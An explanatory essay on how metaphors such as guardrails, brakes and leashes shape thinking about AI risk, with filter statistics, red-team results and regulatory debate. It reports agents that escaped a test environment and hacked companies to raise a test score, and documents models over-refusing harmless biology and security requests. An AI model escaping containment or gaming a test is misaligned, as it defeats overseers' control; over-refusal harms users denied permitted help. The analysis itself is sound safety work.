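# Brakes, Guardrails, Kill Switches and Seat Belts: How Metaphors Shape the Understanding of AI Risk

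## What a metaphor adds to an argument about risk

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of its everyday vocabulary comes from roads and factories. Politicians call for guardrails, executives and their critics argue about brakes, some bills would require a kill switch, and people occasionally compare safety rules to seat belts. People use these metaphors to reason about AI risk as well as to talk about it.

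Suppose a witness tells a legislative committee that AI "needs guardrails". Few listeners will object, though most would struggle to say what the witness has proposed. Yet their knowledge of roads may lead them to believe specific things the witness never said: that somebody knows where the road runs, that somebody has marked its edge, and that the barrier will hold when something hits it.

The source of a metaphor is the familiar thing it borrows from, and the target is the unfamiliar thing it describes. In the guardrail metaphor, the source is a steel barrier beside a road and the target is some limit on an AI system. The listener draws a mapping, which is a set of matches between the two: the car stands for the AI system, the road for its acceptable uses, the drop for the harm, and the barrier for the limit. An entailment is a conclusion the listener draws about the target because it is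 true of the source. The entailments of the guardrail metaphor include that the limit will hold, that there is one edge, and that the edge stays in one place.

Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *Metaphors We Live By*, show how much can ride in on a single comparison. They take metaphor to be a matter of "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another", and their first example is argument as war: people attack a claim, defend a position, win or lose. They also try out a new metaphor, love as a collaborative work of art, and write down some two dozen things that follow from it. Love takes work and compromise. No formula will produce it. It also, apparently, needs funding. Whoever adopts the metaphor for the sake of the first few gets the rest as well, and loses sight of the parts of love that nobody controls, since making a work of art is something people do on purpose. (The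 evidence here is mostly linguistic. Lakoff and Johnson infer how people think from how people talk.)

A metaphor carries over only some features of its source. People at the hearing don't picture the AI measure as a physical barrier made of steel. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) explains this by distinguishing attributes, which belong to one object (the barrier is grey), from relations, which hold between two or more (the barrier stands between the car and the drop). In an analogy, people discard attributes and try to keep relations. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else, even if their shapes differ.

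People also prefer relations that hang together in a system, for instance because one causes another. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle and illustrates it with the comparison of heat to water, which teachers use to explain why a warm house cools in winter. A listener knows that a vessel of water may have a lid on it, and also that a punctured vessel leaks. The leak has a cause in it, so the leak is what the listener carries over to the house. A guardrail has a structure of the same kind. In Gentner's notation it would run roughly:

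CAUSE { AND [ DRIFTS-TOWARDS (car, drop), STANDS-BETWEEN (barrier, car, drop) ], STAYS-ON (car, road) }

The guardrail metaphor matches the car to the AI system, the barrier to a limit and the drop to harm. Because a guardrail keeps the car on the road, the listener infers that the limit keeps the system within its acceptable uses. Nobody has checked that claim; the listener adds it because it completes the pattern. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, a recent overview of the research, calls such additions candidate inferences and gives three tests for them. The structure must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what people already know about the target (here, the AI system), and if there is a goal, the inference should be relevant to it. A legislator can seldom apply the second test, because it requires facts about the AI system that the legislator lacks.

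Metaphor is one of several ways to frame an issue. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, says that people who frame an issue define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a treatment. Someone who talks of guardrails does most of this with one word. The problem is straying from a good road, the cause is a loss of control, and the treatment is a barrier at the side. Nobody is to blame for building the road or driving on it. Entman adds that what people leave out of a frame can matter as much as what they put in. The guardrail metaphor leaves out whether to take this road at all, and how fast to drive.

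Wording like this can strongly affect people's choices. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72 percent chose one programme when told it would save 200 people for certain, but 22 percent chose it when told that 400 people would die. People were choosing between numbers, though, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience, so measuring the effect of safety metaphors requires experiments on metaphor.

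### Labels and premises

A metaphor can serve as a label or as a premise in an argument. An engineer who tells a colleague that "the guardrail blocked that request" is using a label for software or training that blocks or alters certain inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system. The sentence doesn't rely on any comparison with roads. Someone who argues that rules for AI need not slow anybody down, because mountain roads have guardrails and the traffic still gets through, is using the comparison as a premise. One rough way to tell the two uses apart is to replace the metaphor with a duller word. "The filter blocked that request" means the same as the original. But in "AI companies have filters, so rules need not slow anybody down", the first half no longer supports the second.

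A metaphor causes problems when people accept it as a label and then unknowingly use it as a premise. Critics of the word "guardrail" mostly object to something like this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy: S is similar to T in certain respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and adding more similarities does not necessarily strengthen the argument. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments are too, because the similarity has nothing to do with being found in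 groups.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set conditions for when a similarity is relevant, two of which matter most here. First, the features that source and target share must be causally connected to the feature that the arguer wants to carry over. Second, nobody must have shown that the target lacks the properties essential to the result in the source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal condition is a little too strict, since it would rule out analogies in mathematics and Benjamin Franklin's guess of 1749 that lightning, like the electricity in his laboratory, would be drawn to metal points. Franklin had no causal account, only a list of twelve properties that the two shared, and he called for an experiment to test his guess. The strict condition still seems right for safety devices, because the claim is always that the device brings about a result.

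A roadside barrier works because engineers know roughly how heavy the vehicles are and how fast they travel, the edge of the road does not move, and drivers do not usually look for gaps. If an AI measure shares these features, comparing it to a barrier gives a fair impression of its reliability. A program that can open only the web pages on a short fixed list has much of what makes a barrier work, because its limit is definite and an engineer can test all of it. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is also meant to prevent harm, but it has little in common with a barrier because some users will spend hours looking for a wording that gets through.

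A metaphor can still give an argument a weaker kind of support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they had inhabitants. The logician Susan Stebbing thought the argument suggestive, because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the properties that might settle the question. Both reactions apply to safety metaphors. "Cars became safer once they had seat belts, so look for something that does the same job for AI" is a sensible way to start a research project, but as evidence that such a thing exists or would work, it is about as weak as Reid's argument for life on other planets.

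### Hazards, events and layers

In safety engineering, a hazard is a thing or condition that can cause harm, such as a tank of petrol or a car at speed. An event is the moment when control is lost, such as when the tank leaks or the car hits a wall. Harm is the resulting damage to people, property or the environment. Preventive measures, such as brakes, make the event less likely, while protective measures, such as seat belts, reduce the harm once it has happened.

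Whether a safeguard counts as preventive or protective depends on the event in question. A guardrail is protective with respect to leaving the lane, because it doesn't stop a driver from falling asleep and drifting out of it, but preventive with respect to going over the cliff. People who disagree about whether an AI measure "prevents" harm may have different events in mind.

Engineers rarely rely on a single safety measure. In a chemical plant, a control system keeps the pressure within range, an alarm calls an operator if it rises, an automatic shutdown cuts the feed if the operator does nothing, a relief valve vents the vessel, and a wall around the tank catches spills. These are layers of protection, independent measures arranged so that one can fail without disaster. The protection depends mostly on their independence. If each of three layers fails one time in ten and the failures are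 unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a common cause, such as a power cut, disables all three one time in fifty, the chance of losing them all is about one in fifty, some twenty times higher, and adding a fourth layer on the same power supply would barely change it. A company that checks an AI system's answers with a second copy of the same system runs a similar risk, because both copies may miss the same errors.

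### Five questions

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on data instead of writing rules by hand. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Deploying a model means making it available for use, either to the public or within the company that made it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot recall every copy.

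With these in hand, five questions bring out most of what a safety metaphor leaves vague.

1. What does the device act on? A brake slows one car. In AI the object may be a single answer, a whole system, one company or the entire industry, and people use the same word for all four. "AI needs brakes" could mean that an agent should stop before it deletes a file, or that every developer should stop training larger models.

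2. At what moment does it act? It could be before training, before deployment, in the middle of a task, or after somebody has come to harm. A measure that works very well at one of these moments may be useless at the others.

3. Who operates it? Drivers brake to save their own necks. A company that slows down bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit may go to strangers, so the presence of a pedal tells one little about whether anybody will press it.

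4. What must somebody notice first? A seat belt locks without anyone having seen the danger coming. A brake is no help to a driver who has not seen the obstacle, and a stop button needs someone to realise that there is something to stop.

5. What remains if it fails? A car whose brakes give out still has belts, airbags and, with luck, a guardrail. If the maker of an open-weight model has relied on being able to withdraw it, there may be nothing behind that.

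Readers can ask all five questions without technical knowledge. They can use them to apply Hesse's conditions without first deciding what an AI system is "really like".

### The objection that analogies should go

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) argues for dropping most comparisons for AI. The post quotes ten, including an alien species, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. (The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55.) Barnett objects that such comparisons tell people almost nothing about how real AI systems behave, yet give the impression that the speaker has a definite and credible model of them. He advises people to "Use detailed object-level arguments instead!"

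Barnett's sharpest objection in the post is to how analogies are selected. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and still attack its owner once it has grown up. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised AI could turn on people, but showing that this is likely requires a reason to think AI resembles a chimpanzee more than a golden retriever, and choosing the frightening animal does not provide one. Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea or paint a picture, and allows that past cases can be evidence of how often something happens, provided that the arguer looks for all the relevant cases and not just the ones that support the argument.

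Barnett was writing about comparisons for AI itself, but the point also applies to comparisons with safety devices. A speaker who wants to reassure can choose a guardrail over a flood levee, which is also a barrier along an edge but has a less reassuring history.

In the comments under Barnett's post, David Manheim replied that the alternative to analogy was not really available, because the systems do not exist yet and nobody has a theory that predicts how they will behave. Barnett had described his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor of movement in a straight line, and that Barnett gave no reason to think AI will move that way. He called the result "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". This is a little harsh on Barnett, who had said that the passage was a picture and not an argument.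 Manheim's reply also doesn't defend the chimpanzee comparison, but it counts against the hope that plain technical language would be free of metaphor.

The technical language of AI is full of old metaphors, such as neural networks, learning, training, reward and attention. These words rarely mislead specialists, who rely on exact definitions instead of the original comparisons. An artificial neuron, for example, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function, and engineers don't infer from its name that it shares other traits with a brain cell. "Guardrail" has a technical definition too, but a legislator at a hearing has probably never encountered it and so reasons from what they know about guardrails on roads.

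Even if we cannot avoid metaphors, we can test them, and some have failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched spectral lines for the patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines quite differently. The comparison had been specific enough for evidence to count against it. The encyclopedia also describes a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers begin to produce data that fit it.

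Chris Leong, another commenter on Barnett's post, proposed an easy test, which is to offer a second plausible analogy alongside the first and say where AI lies between the two. A levee can be the second analogy to a guardrail. Levee engineers expect the water to rise, plan for the day it comes over the top, and know that people build houses behind a levee because it is there. A legislator who hears that AI needs levees will probably ask how high the water could get. For AI, whose abilities grow from year to year, this means asking how capable the systems could become. The same question applies if the safeguards are called guardrails, but the image of a mountain road would not prompt anyone to ask it.

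## Guardrails: a fixed barrier and a filter that works by probability

A road guardrail is a steel beam on a row of posts. It has no moving parts and no operator. When a car leaves its lane and strikes the beam at a shallow angle, the beam bends, absorbs part of the energy and turns the car back along the road, whether or not the driver is awake. Hitting a steel beam is dangerous too, so engineers install one only where going off the road would probably be worse. They also know roughly what it will withstand, because they crash-test it. A standard American test uses a small car and a pickup truck, each hitting the barrier at about 100 km/h and an angle of 25 degrees.

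How much of this applies to AI depends on what the speaker means by "guardrail", and people use the word for at least five different things.

### The senses of the word

Engineers mostly use "guardrail" to mean a filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), a paper on the safety of AI agents, describes guardrails as a simple mechanism that screens a model's inputs or outputs during use and refuses whatever looks unsafe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly defines a guardrail as something that checks an AI's output before it can affect the world and acts when a probability crosses a set level.

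The word also covers trained refusal, where the developer trains the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. No separate part of the system is then the guardrail, since the same weights that produce a poem also produce the refusal. A third sense is a limit on an agent's permissions. An agent without the password to a database cannot delete it, however badly its reasoning goes. (Some guardrails amount to much less. The British digital agency dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) mentions polite instructions in the text that the model receives.)

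"Guardrail" can also mean a rule for people. Some speakers use the word for a company's policy on releasing models, and many use it for laws. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article by Coglianese and Crum in *Risk Analysis*, quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's call for "government-imposed guardrails", and Australia's government has used the word for a set of proposed legal duties. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) covers nearly all of these uses by defining guardrails as the "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries that constrain AI behavior".

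| What "guardrail" means | What it acts on | When it acts | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | One request or reply | While someone is using the model | It misses a harmful request or blocks a harmless one |
| Trained refusal | One request | While someone is using the model | A user finds a wording that the model will answer |
| Limit on permissions | An agent's tools and access | Each time the agent tries to act | Somebody granted too much access |
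| Company policy | Staff and products | Mostly before release | The company ignores it or rewrites it |
| Law | Companies | When a regulator enforces it | Nobody enforces it, or the harm falls outside it |

The limit on permissions is the closest to a steel beam, for the same reasons as the fixed list of web pages mentioned earlier, and it needs no attention once it is in place. A filter is a much looser match. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if the agent has broad access to tools. Some harms cannot be undone, so it is often safer to step in before the agent acts.

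### How a filter works

The developer first writes down what counts as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this document the filter's constitution. The developer then gathers or generates examples of harmful and harmless content and uses them to train a classifier, a smaller AI model that only sorts content into those two categories.

When a request comes in, the classifier gives it a score, which is roughly an estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. One of the simplest kinds of classifier computes

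score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is a list of numbers representing the text, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter of this form at Anthropic. They take x from numbers that the chatbot computes anyway as it reads and writes, so the filter costs very little to run.

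The software then compares the score with a threshold and lets the request through if the score is below it. If the score is higher, the software may refuse, call in a person, or hand the request to a less capable model.

A biology student and someone planning an attack might ask how a virus enters a cell in exactly the same words. The scores of harmless and harmful requests therefore overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the opposite.

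Where to put the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful one through and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.8 percent likely to be innocent. This rests on the strong assumption that the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, but it shows why a cautious company would knowingly turn away honest customers.

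Anthropic openly sets its cybersecurity filters to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) explains. The company calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A weaker model answers requests that fall within the margin. The margin also limits the harm from some attacks, since someone who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material.

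### Why 99 percent is less than it sounds

Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of harmful attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts is more likely than not to let at least one through in 69 attempts, and the chance rises to 63 percent in 100. A filter that stops 99.9 percent lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10 percent, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63 percent again.

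Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of getting past the filter. Someone who sends the same request repeatedly will usually get much the same score each time, so the repeats gain little. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. Much also depends on whether the company is watching, because it can close an account after the tenth blocked request and prevent the hundredth. Roadside barriers don't have this problem, because drivers who hit one don't keep trying to get past it.

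The second calculation concerns everybody else. Take a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. A filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will produce

99 correct blocks and 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests were harmful. The filter is as accurate as before, but harmful requests are so rare that, even with a small error rate, it blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. A company whose staff read every blocked request would pay for about 10,000 readings to find 99 harmful ones.

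A filter is tolerable on general traffic only if its false alarm rate is far below 1 percent, and the best published rates are that low. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, while their new one flagged 0.05 percent when they ran it alongside the live service. On a million requests, that is about 500 flags instead of 3,800, including correct ones. The new system uses two filters in sequence. In one version, a filter that takes little compute reads everything and passes about 10 percent on to a more accurate one. Because the first filter never refuses a request, it can be set to flag requests more readily.

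They also had people attack the filters. The attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a method that worked on more than five counted as a serious weakness. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system, and 2 in 226,000 on an intermediate design. After more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody had found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. These numbers are impressive, but they come from the company that built the filters, and Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, someone who makes several hundred thousand attempts can expect to succeed a few times.

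### Who gets blocked

An average over all traffic doesn't show which users the filters affect most, because most people never ask a chatbot about toxins. The filters interfered with outside testing of Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100 percent of questions about biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35 percent.

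In biology this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the filter's constitution and retrained the filter, and in its tests about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Moving a threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a filter that has learned to distinguish the cases better can reduce both. Anthropic's statement that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful material is much less precise than the 85 percent figure.

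The boundary of what the filter blocks moved a long way within two months, and it also differs between users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a single model offered under two names, one with strong safeguards for all users and one for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work. The guardrail metaphor doesn't fit this arrangement well, because a road barrier is in the same place for every driver.

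Outside measurements vary widely from model to model. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8 did, but it also refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. The paper warns against reading a refusal as proof that the model detected a danger, because a model that avoided anything biological would also refuse most toxins.

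A filter's catch rate also depends on what counts as "caught". *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. The defence could refer doubtful items to a person. Depending on how one counts the referrals, the same run caught 94.77 percent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 11.70 percent, or 0.80 percent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.51 percent. Neither pair of figures includes the share of all traffic sent to a human reviewer, which was 68.5 percent, a workload few businesses could sustain.

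A legislator who hears that a system has guardrails would learn more from the share of attacks the filter misses, the share of harmless requests it blocks, the share of requests it refers to a person, and the number of attempts the testers made. What the filter looks for also matters. The IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, written for compliance staff, points out that filters catch clear categories fixed in advance and do not assess whether an answer creates a legal risk. A polite reply that gave a customer the wrong refund terms would probably pass.

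### A hierarchy of controls

In a December 2024 white paper, John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argue that the guardrail metaphor is too simple. They look to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways of controlling risk, especially in general-purpose AI (University of York, *New white paper*, 2024). They propose a hierarchy of controls with layers of protection instead of a single barrier.

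The hierarchy of controls, an old tool from workplace safety, ranks measures by how reliable they are. Those at the top depend least on anyone behaving well. The best measure is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is substitution, which replaces it with something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as a guard over a blade, rank third, followed by administrative controls, such as training and warning signs, and then protective equipment, such as a hard hat. A factory manager should therefore ask whether a load needs to hang over a walkway before handing out hard hats.

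An agent that tidies up a company's customer records might delete them by mistake. To eliminate the hazard, the company could keep the agent away from the records and have an ordinary program do the tidying. It could also substitute a copy for the live database. An engineering control would be an account that cannot delete records, or a filter that screens the agent's commands. Administrative controls include a rule that an employee must approve large changes and an instruction telling the agent to be careful. A backup is the closest equivalent to protective equipment such as a hard hat.

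People call several of these measures guardrails, which obscures how much more effective the restricted account is than the line of instructions. The hierarchy shows that difference and puts the question of whether the agent should be doing the task at all at the top.

Engineers can estimate the risk that remains after several layers of protection by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the agent does 10,000 jobs a year and attempts a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000, or ten times a year. If the filter misses 1 in 20 of these commands, one gets through about every two years. If the account has the wrong permissions 1 time in 50, the agent deletes the records about once a century. If the backup fails 1 time in 10, the company permanently loses its records about once in a thousand years. Engineers count a layer only if it is independent of the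 others. If the faulty permissions also let the agent erase the backup, the backup doesn't count, and the estimate for permanent loss goes back to about once a century.

The method depends on accurate failure rates. Engineers can measure how often a relief valve sticks, and studying the valve does not change that rate, but a filter may fail more often once people have studied how to get past it. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), the industry has already settled on layers, with checks on inputs, outputs and agents' actions and continual testing by simulated attackers. But the evidence that these layers work is mostly empirical, and guardrails "rarely guarantee safety". A calculation like the one above can show which layer matters most, but its figure of a thousand years is too uncertain to rely on.

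Some of the York group have since shifted their focus from the barrier to the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, including McDermid, 2025) proposes a way to build a safety case for AI, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Leashes

Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, have a different complaint. By guardrails they mean a kind of law, and they think it suits AI badly.

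Their argument starts with the kind of regulation that a guardrail implies. This is a fixed rule that bans or requires an action or sets a level of performance, and then protects people without further human involvement. To write such a rule, a regulator must know in advance what to require. That works when products are fairly similar, stay the same for a while, and cause problems that people understand.

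Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets none of these conditions. One system looks for skin cancer, another recommends films, and a general-purpose chatbot may do almost anything its users think of. The systems differ in design and training data, and they change quickly. Their harms also have little in common. Coglianese and Crum describe a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, a 14-year-old whose suicide a coroner linked partly to social media, and an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Regulators also tend to know less about these systems and their harms than developers do. Coglianese and Crum add that much of the benefit of AI comes from uses nobody foresaw, which fixed barriers would block along with the dangerous ones.

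Their example of a rule that fails is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban might even prevent developers from finding and correcting the problem.

Coglianese and Crum instead want a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end. The legal equivalent is management-based regulation, which requires each firm to identify the risks of its own systems, write a plan for controlling them, carry it out, monitor the results and revise the plan, usually with checks by outside auditors. Lawmakers have used this approach where firms differ too much for uniform rules, as in food safety and chemical plants. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic pollution in American states with planning laws, and less foodborne illness after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They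 would demand more of a firm whose system could do more damage, just as a big dog in a playground needs a stronger leash than a small one in the wilderness.

The objection to fixed rules hardly applies to filters, which developers can retrain in weeks. A filter's weakness is that it works by probability. A leash law would not change that, but it might require a company to measure the filter's error rates and act on them.

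### Who holds the leash

A leash needs somebody to hold it. In the self-driving car that Coglianese and Crum describe, that was the human driver, who sat behind the wheel to take over when the software failed. On a dark night in Arizona in 2018, the software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but could not classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Perhaps so, but a steel barrier does not depend on anyone paying attention.

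People also stop paying attention when they have too much to review. A reviewer who receives 68.5 percent of all traffic, as in the prompt injection study, will soon approve things without reading them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots that ask for help when unsure. If they ask too often, they overwhelm their operators and slow everything down. A dog walker has only one or a few dogs, which move at a speed a person can follow, while a company may run thousands of agents at once.

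Under management-based regulation, the firm holds the leash and has a large say in its length. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", producing plans that nobody follows, and say regulators or third parties will have to audit them. The auditor needs something to check the firm against. The contents of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* list updated thresholds for two of the dangers the company tracks, automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A firm ought to update its thresholds when it learns more about a danger. But it also has a reason to update a threshold it is about to cross, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason led to a change.

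The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a line. He thinks most of these decisions are good. He agrees with the company's conclusion on biological weapons, but he wants to know what number would have changed it.

### The case for fixed limits

Mowshowitz is in effect asking for a guardrail. An engineer can easily tell whether a plan breaks a fixed limit, and compliance can be checked. Coglianese and Crum themselves allow that a law might require chatbots to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. An inspector could test that in a few minutes by typing such a request, whereas lawyers could argue for years over whether a firm's risk management is adequate.

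A fixed limit is also hard to bargain away, which matters most when a company is under pressure. A manager who wants to launch next week can nearly always interpret "appropriate measures" in a way that permits the launch, but would find that much harder with "no agent may have the power to delete this database".

The claim that AI is too varied for fixed rules is also weaker than it first appears. A regulator would need to understand every kind of AI system to prescribe how each should be built, but can forbid a few outcomes knowing only some of the dangers. Help with making a biological weapon is the same harm whether it comes from a chatbot, a research assistant or a coding agent. As Coglianese and Crum note, the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses outright and requires continuous risk management for others. They accept targeted fixed rules, such as these bans, so long as a management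 system covers the rest.

However, a clear guardrail can still fail. The ban on racial variables is easy to check, yet it fails because it restricts the model's inputs, while the harm lies in its outputs. A limit on outcomes, such as a maximum gap between groups in a hiring tool's error rates, addresses the harm more directly. But this guardrail is harder to measure, and someone has to keep measuring it after the tool is in use.

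## Brakes: going faster safely, or being able to slow down

Brakes, unlike guardrails, slow a car down, but only when somebody uses them, so arguments about brakes for AI are mostly about how fast to go and who should decide. People use the word to argue for three different claims. The first is that safety rules will speed AI up, just as drivers dare to go faster in a car with brakes. The second is that an AI system in charge of something like a power grid needs its own emergency brake. The third, and the most prominent since the summer of 2026, is that the AI industry as a whole has no way to slow down, even if everyone in it would like to.

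### Brakes that let a car go faster

The comparison is at least as old as 1942, when the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, saw no paradox in saying that cars are "traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was defending the restrictive practices of big firms, such as patents, secret processes, long contracts, high prices and sometimes cartels, which matters when the line is quoted in favour of safety rules. Investing in a fast-changing market, he wrote, is like shooting at a target that moves jerkily. Firms will invest more if they can protect themselves, so a practice that restricts output today may raise it over the decades. The firm applies these brakes for its own benefit, not for public safety, and they mostly slow down its competitors.

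In 2024 Arati Prabhakar, then head of the White House science office, used the comparison to argue for AI safeguards, and Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School used it in February 2026. People who apply it to AI usually mean that a technology will be adopted sooner if the public trusts somebody to stop it when it goes wrong.

The claim about cars is true, and a little physics shows how far it goes. To stop, a driver needs a distance of

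d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the road the car covers before the driver's foot reaches the pedal, and the second is the road it covers while braking. Suppose that fog lets the driver see 60 metres ahead and that t is 1.5 seconds. With weak brakes (a = 3.5 m/s²), the fastest speed at which the car can stop within 60 metres is about 57 km/h. With brakes twice as strong, it is about 73 km/h.

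But a driver who uses up that whole gain is no safer than before. The car still has only just enough room to stop, and if the brakes fail completely, it crashes with about 60 percent more energy. An AI company that improves its safeguards in order to release more powerful models sooner is making the same trade. That may be a good trade, but the company can't count the same improvement as a gain in both speed and safety.

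The argument also assumes that the driver wants to stop in time, which is less certain when most of the people hurt in a crash would be strangers. And brakes only speed up a driver who would otherwise have driven slowly out of fear. That may well describe a hospital that won't buy a diagnostic tool until somebody vouches for it, but a company already moving as fast as it can won't speed up because a law makes it fit brakes.

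### Stopping distance and late detection

The same formula shows why it matters when somebody notices a danger. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a typical figure for a dry road, the distances are:

| Speed | Before braking starts | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 14 m | 35 m |
| 100 km/h | 42 m | 55 m | 97 m |

Doubling a car's speed from 50 to 100 km/h nearly triples its stopping distance. If a child steps into the road 35 metres ahead, a car doing 50 km/h just manages to stop. At 100 km/h, the car covers 42 metres before the driver touches the brake pedal, so it reaches the child at full speed, and better brakes would make no difference.

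For AI, the reaction time is the interval between a model acquiring a dangerous ability and somebody noticing, deciding what to do and doing it. The faster models improve, the more capable they become in that interval. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers. If he is right, a company that needs three months to recognise and fix such a problem would use up between a quarter and a half of the time available.

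The braking term has no such counterpart. Nobody knows the value of a for AI, or even what it would measure. In one respect an AI company has better brakes than a car, because software has no momentum and managers can halt a training run in an afternoon. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident. But a stopped car is safe, while a company that stops training still has all the models it trained before, and so do its customers. People keep finding new uses for those models, good and bad, and nobody can recall them if the weights are public.

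A moving car is dangerous because of its speed, but much of the danger from AI comes from how capable the models already are. The speed of AI development matters mainly because it determines how much time everyone has to prepare.

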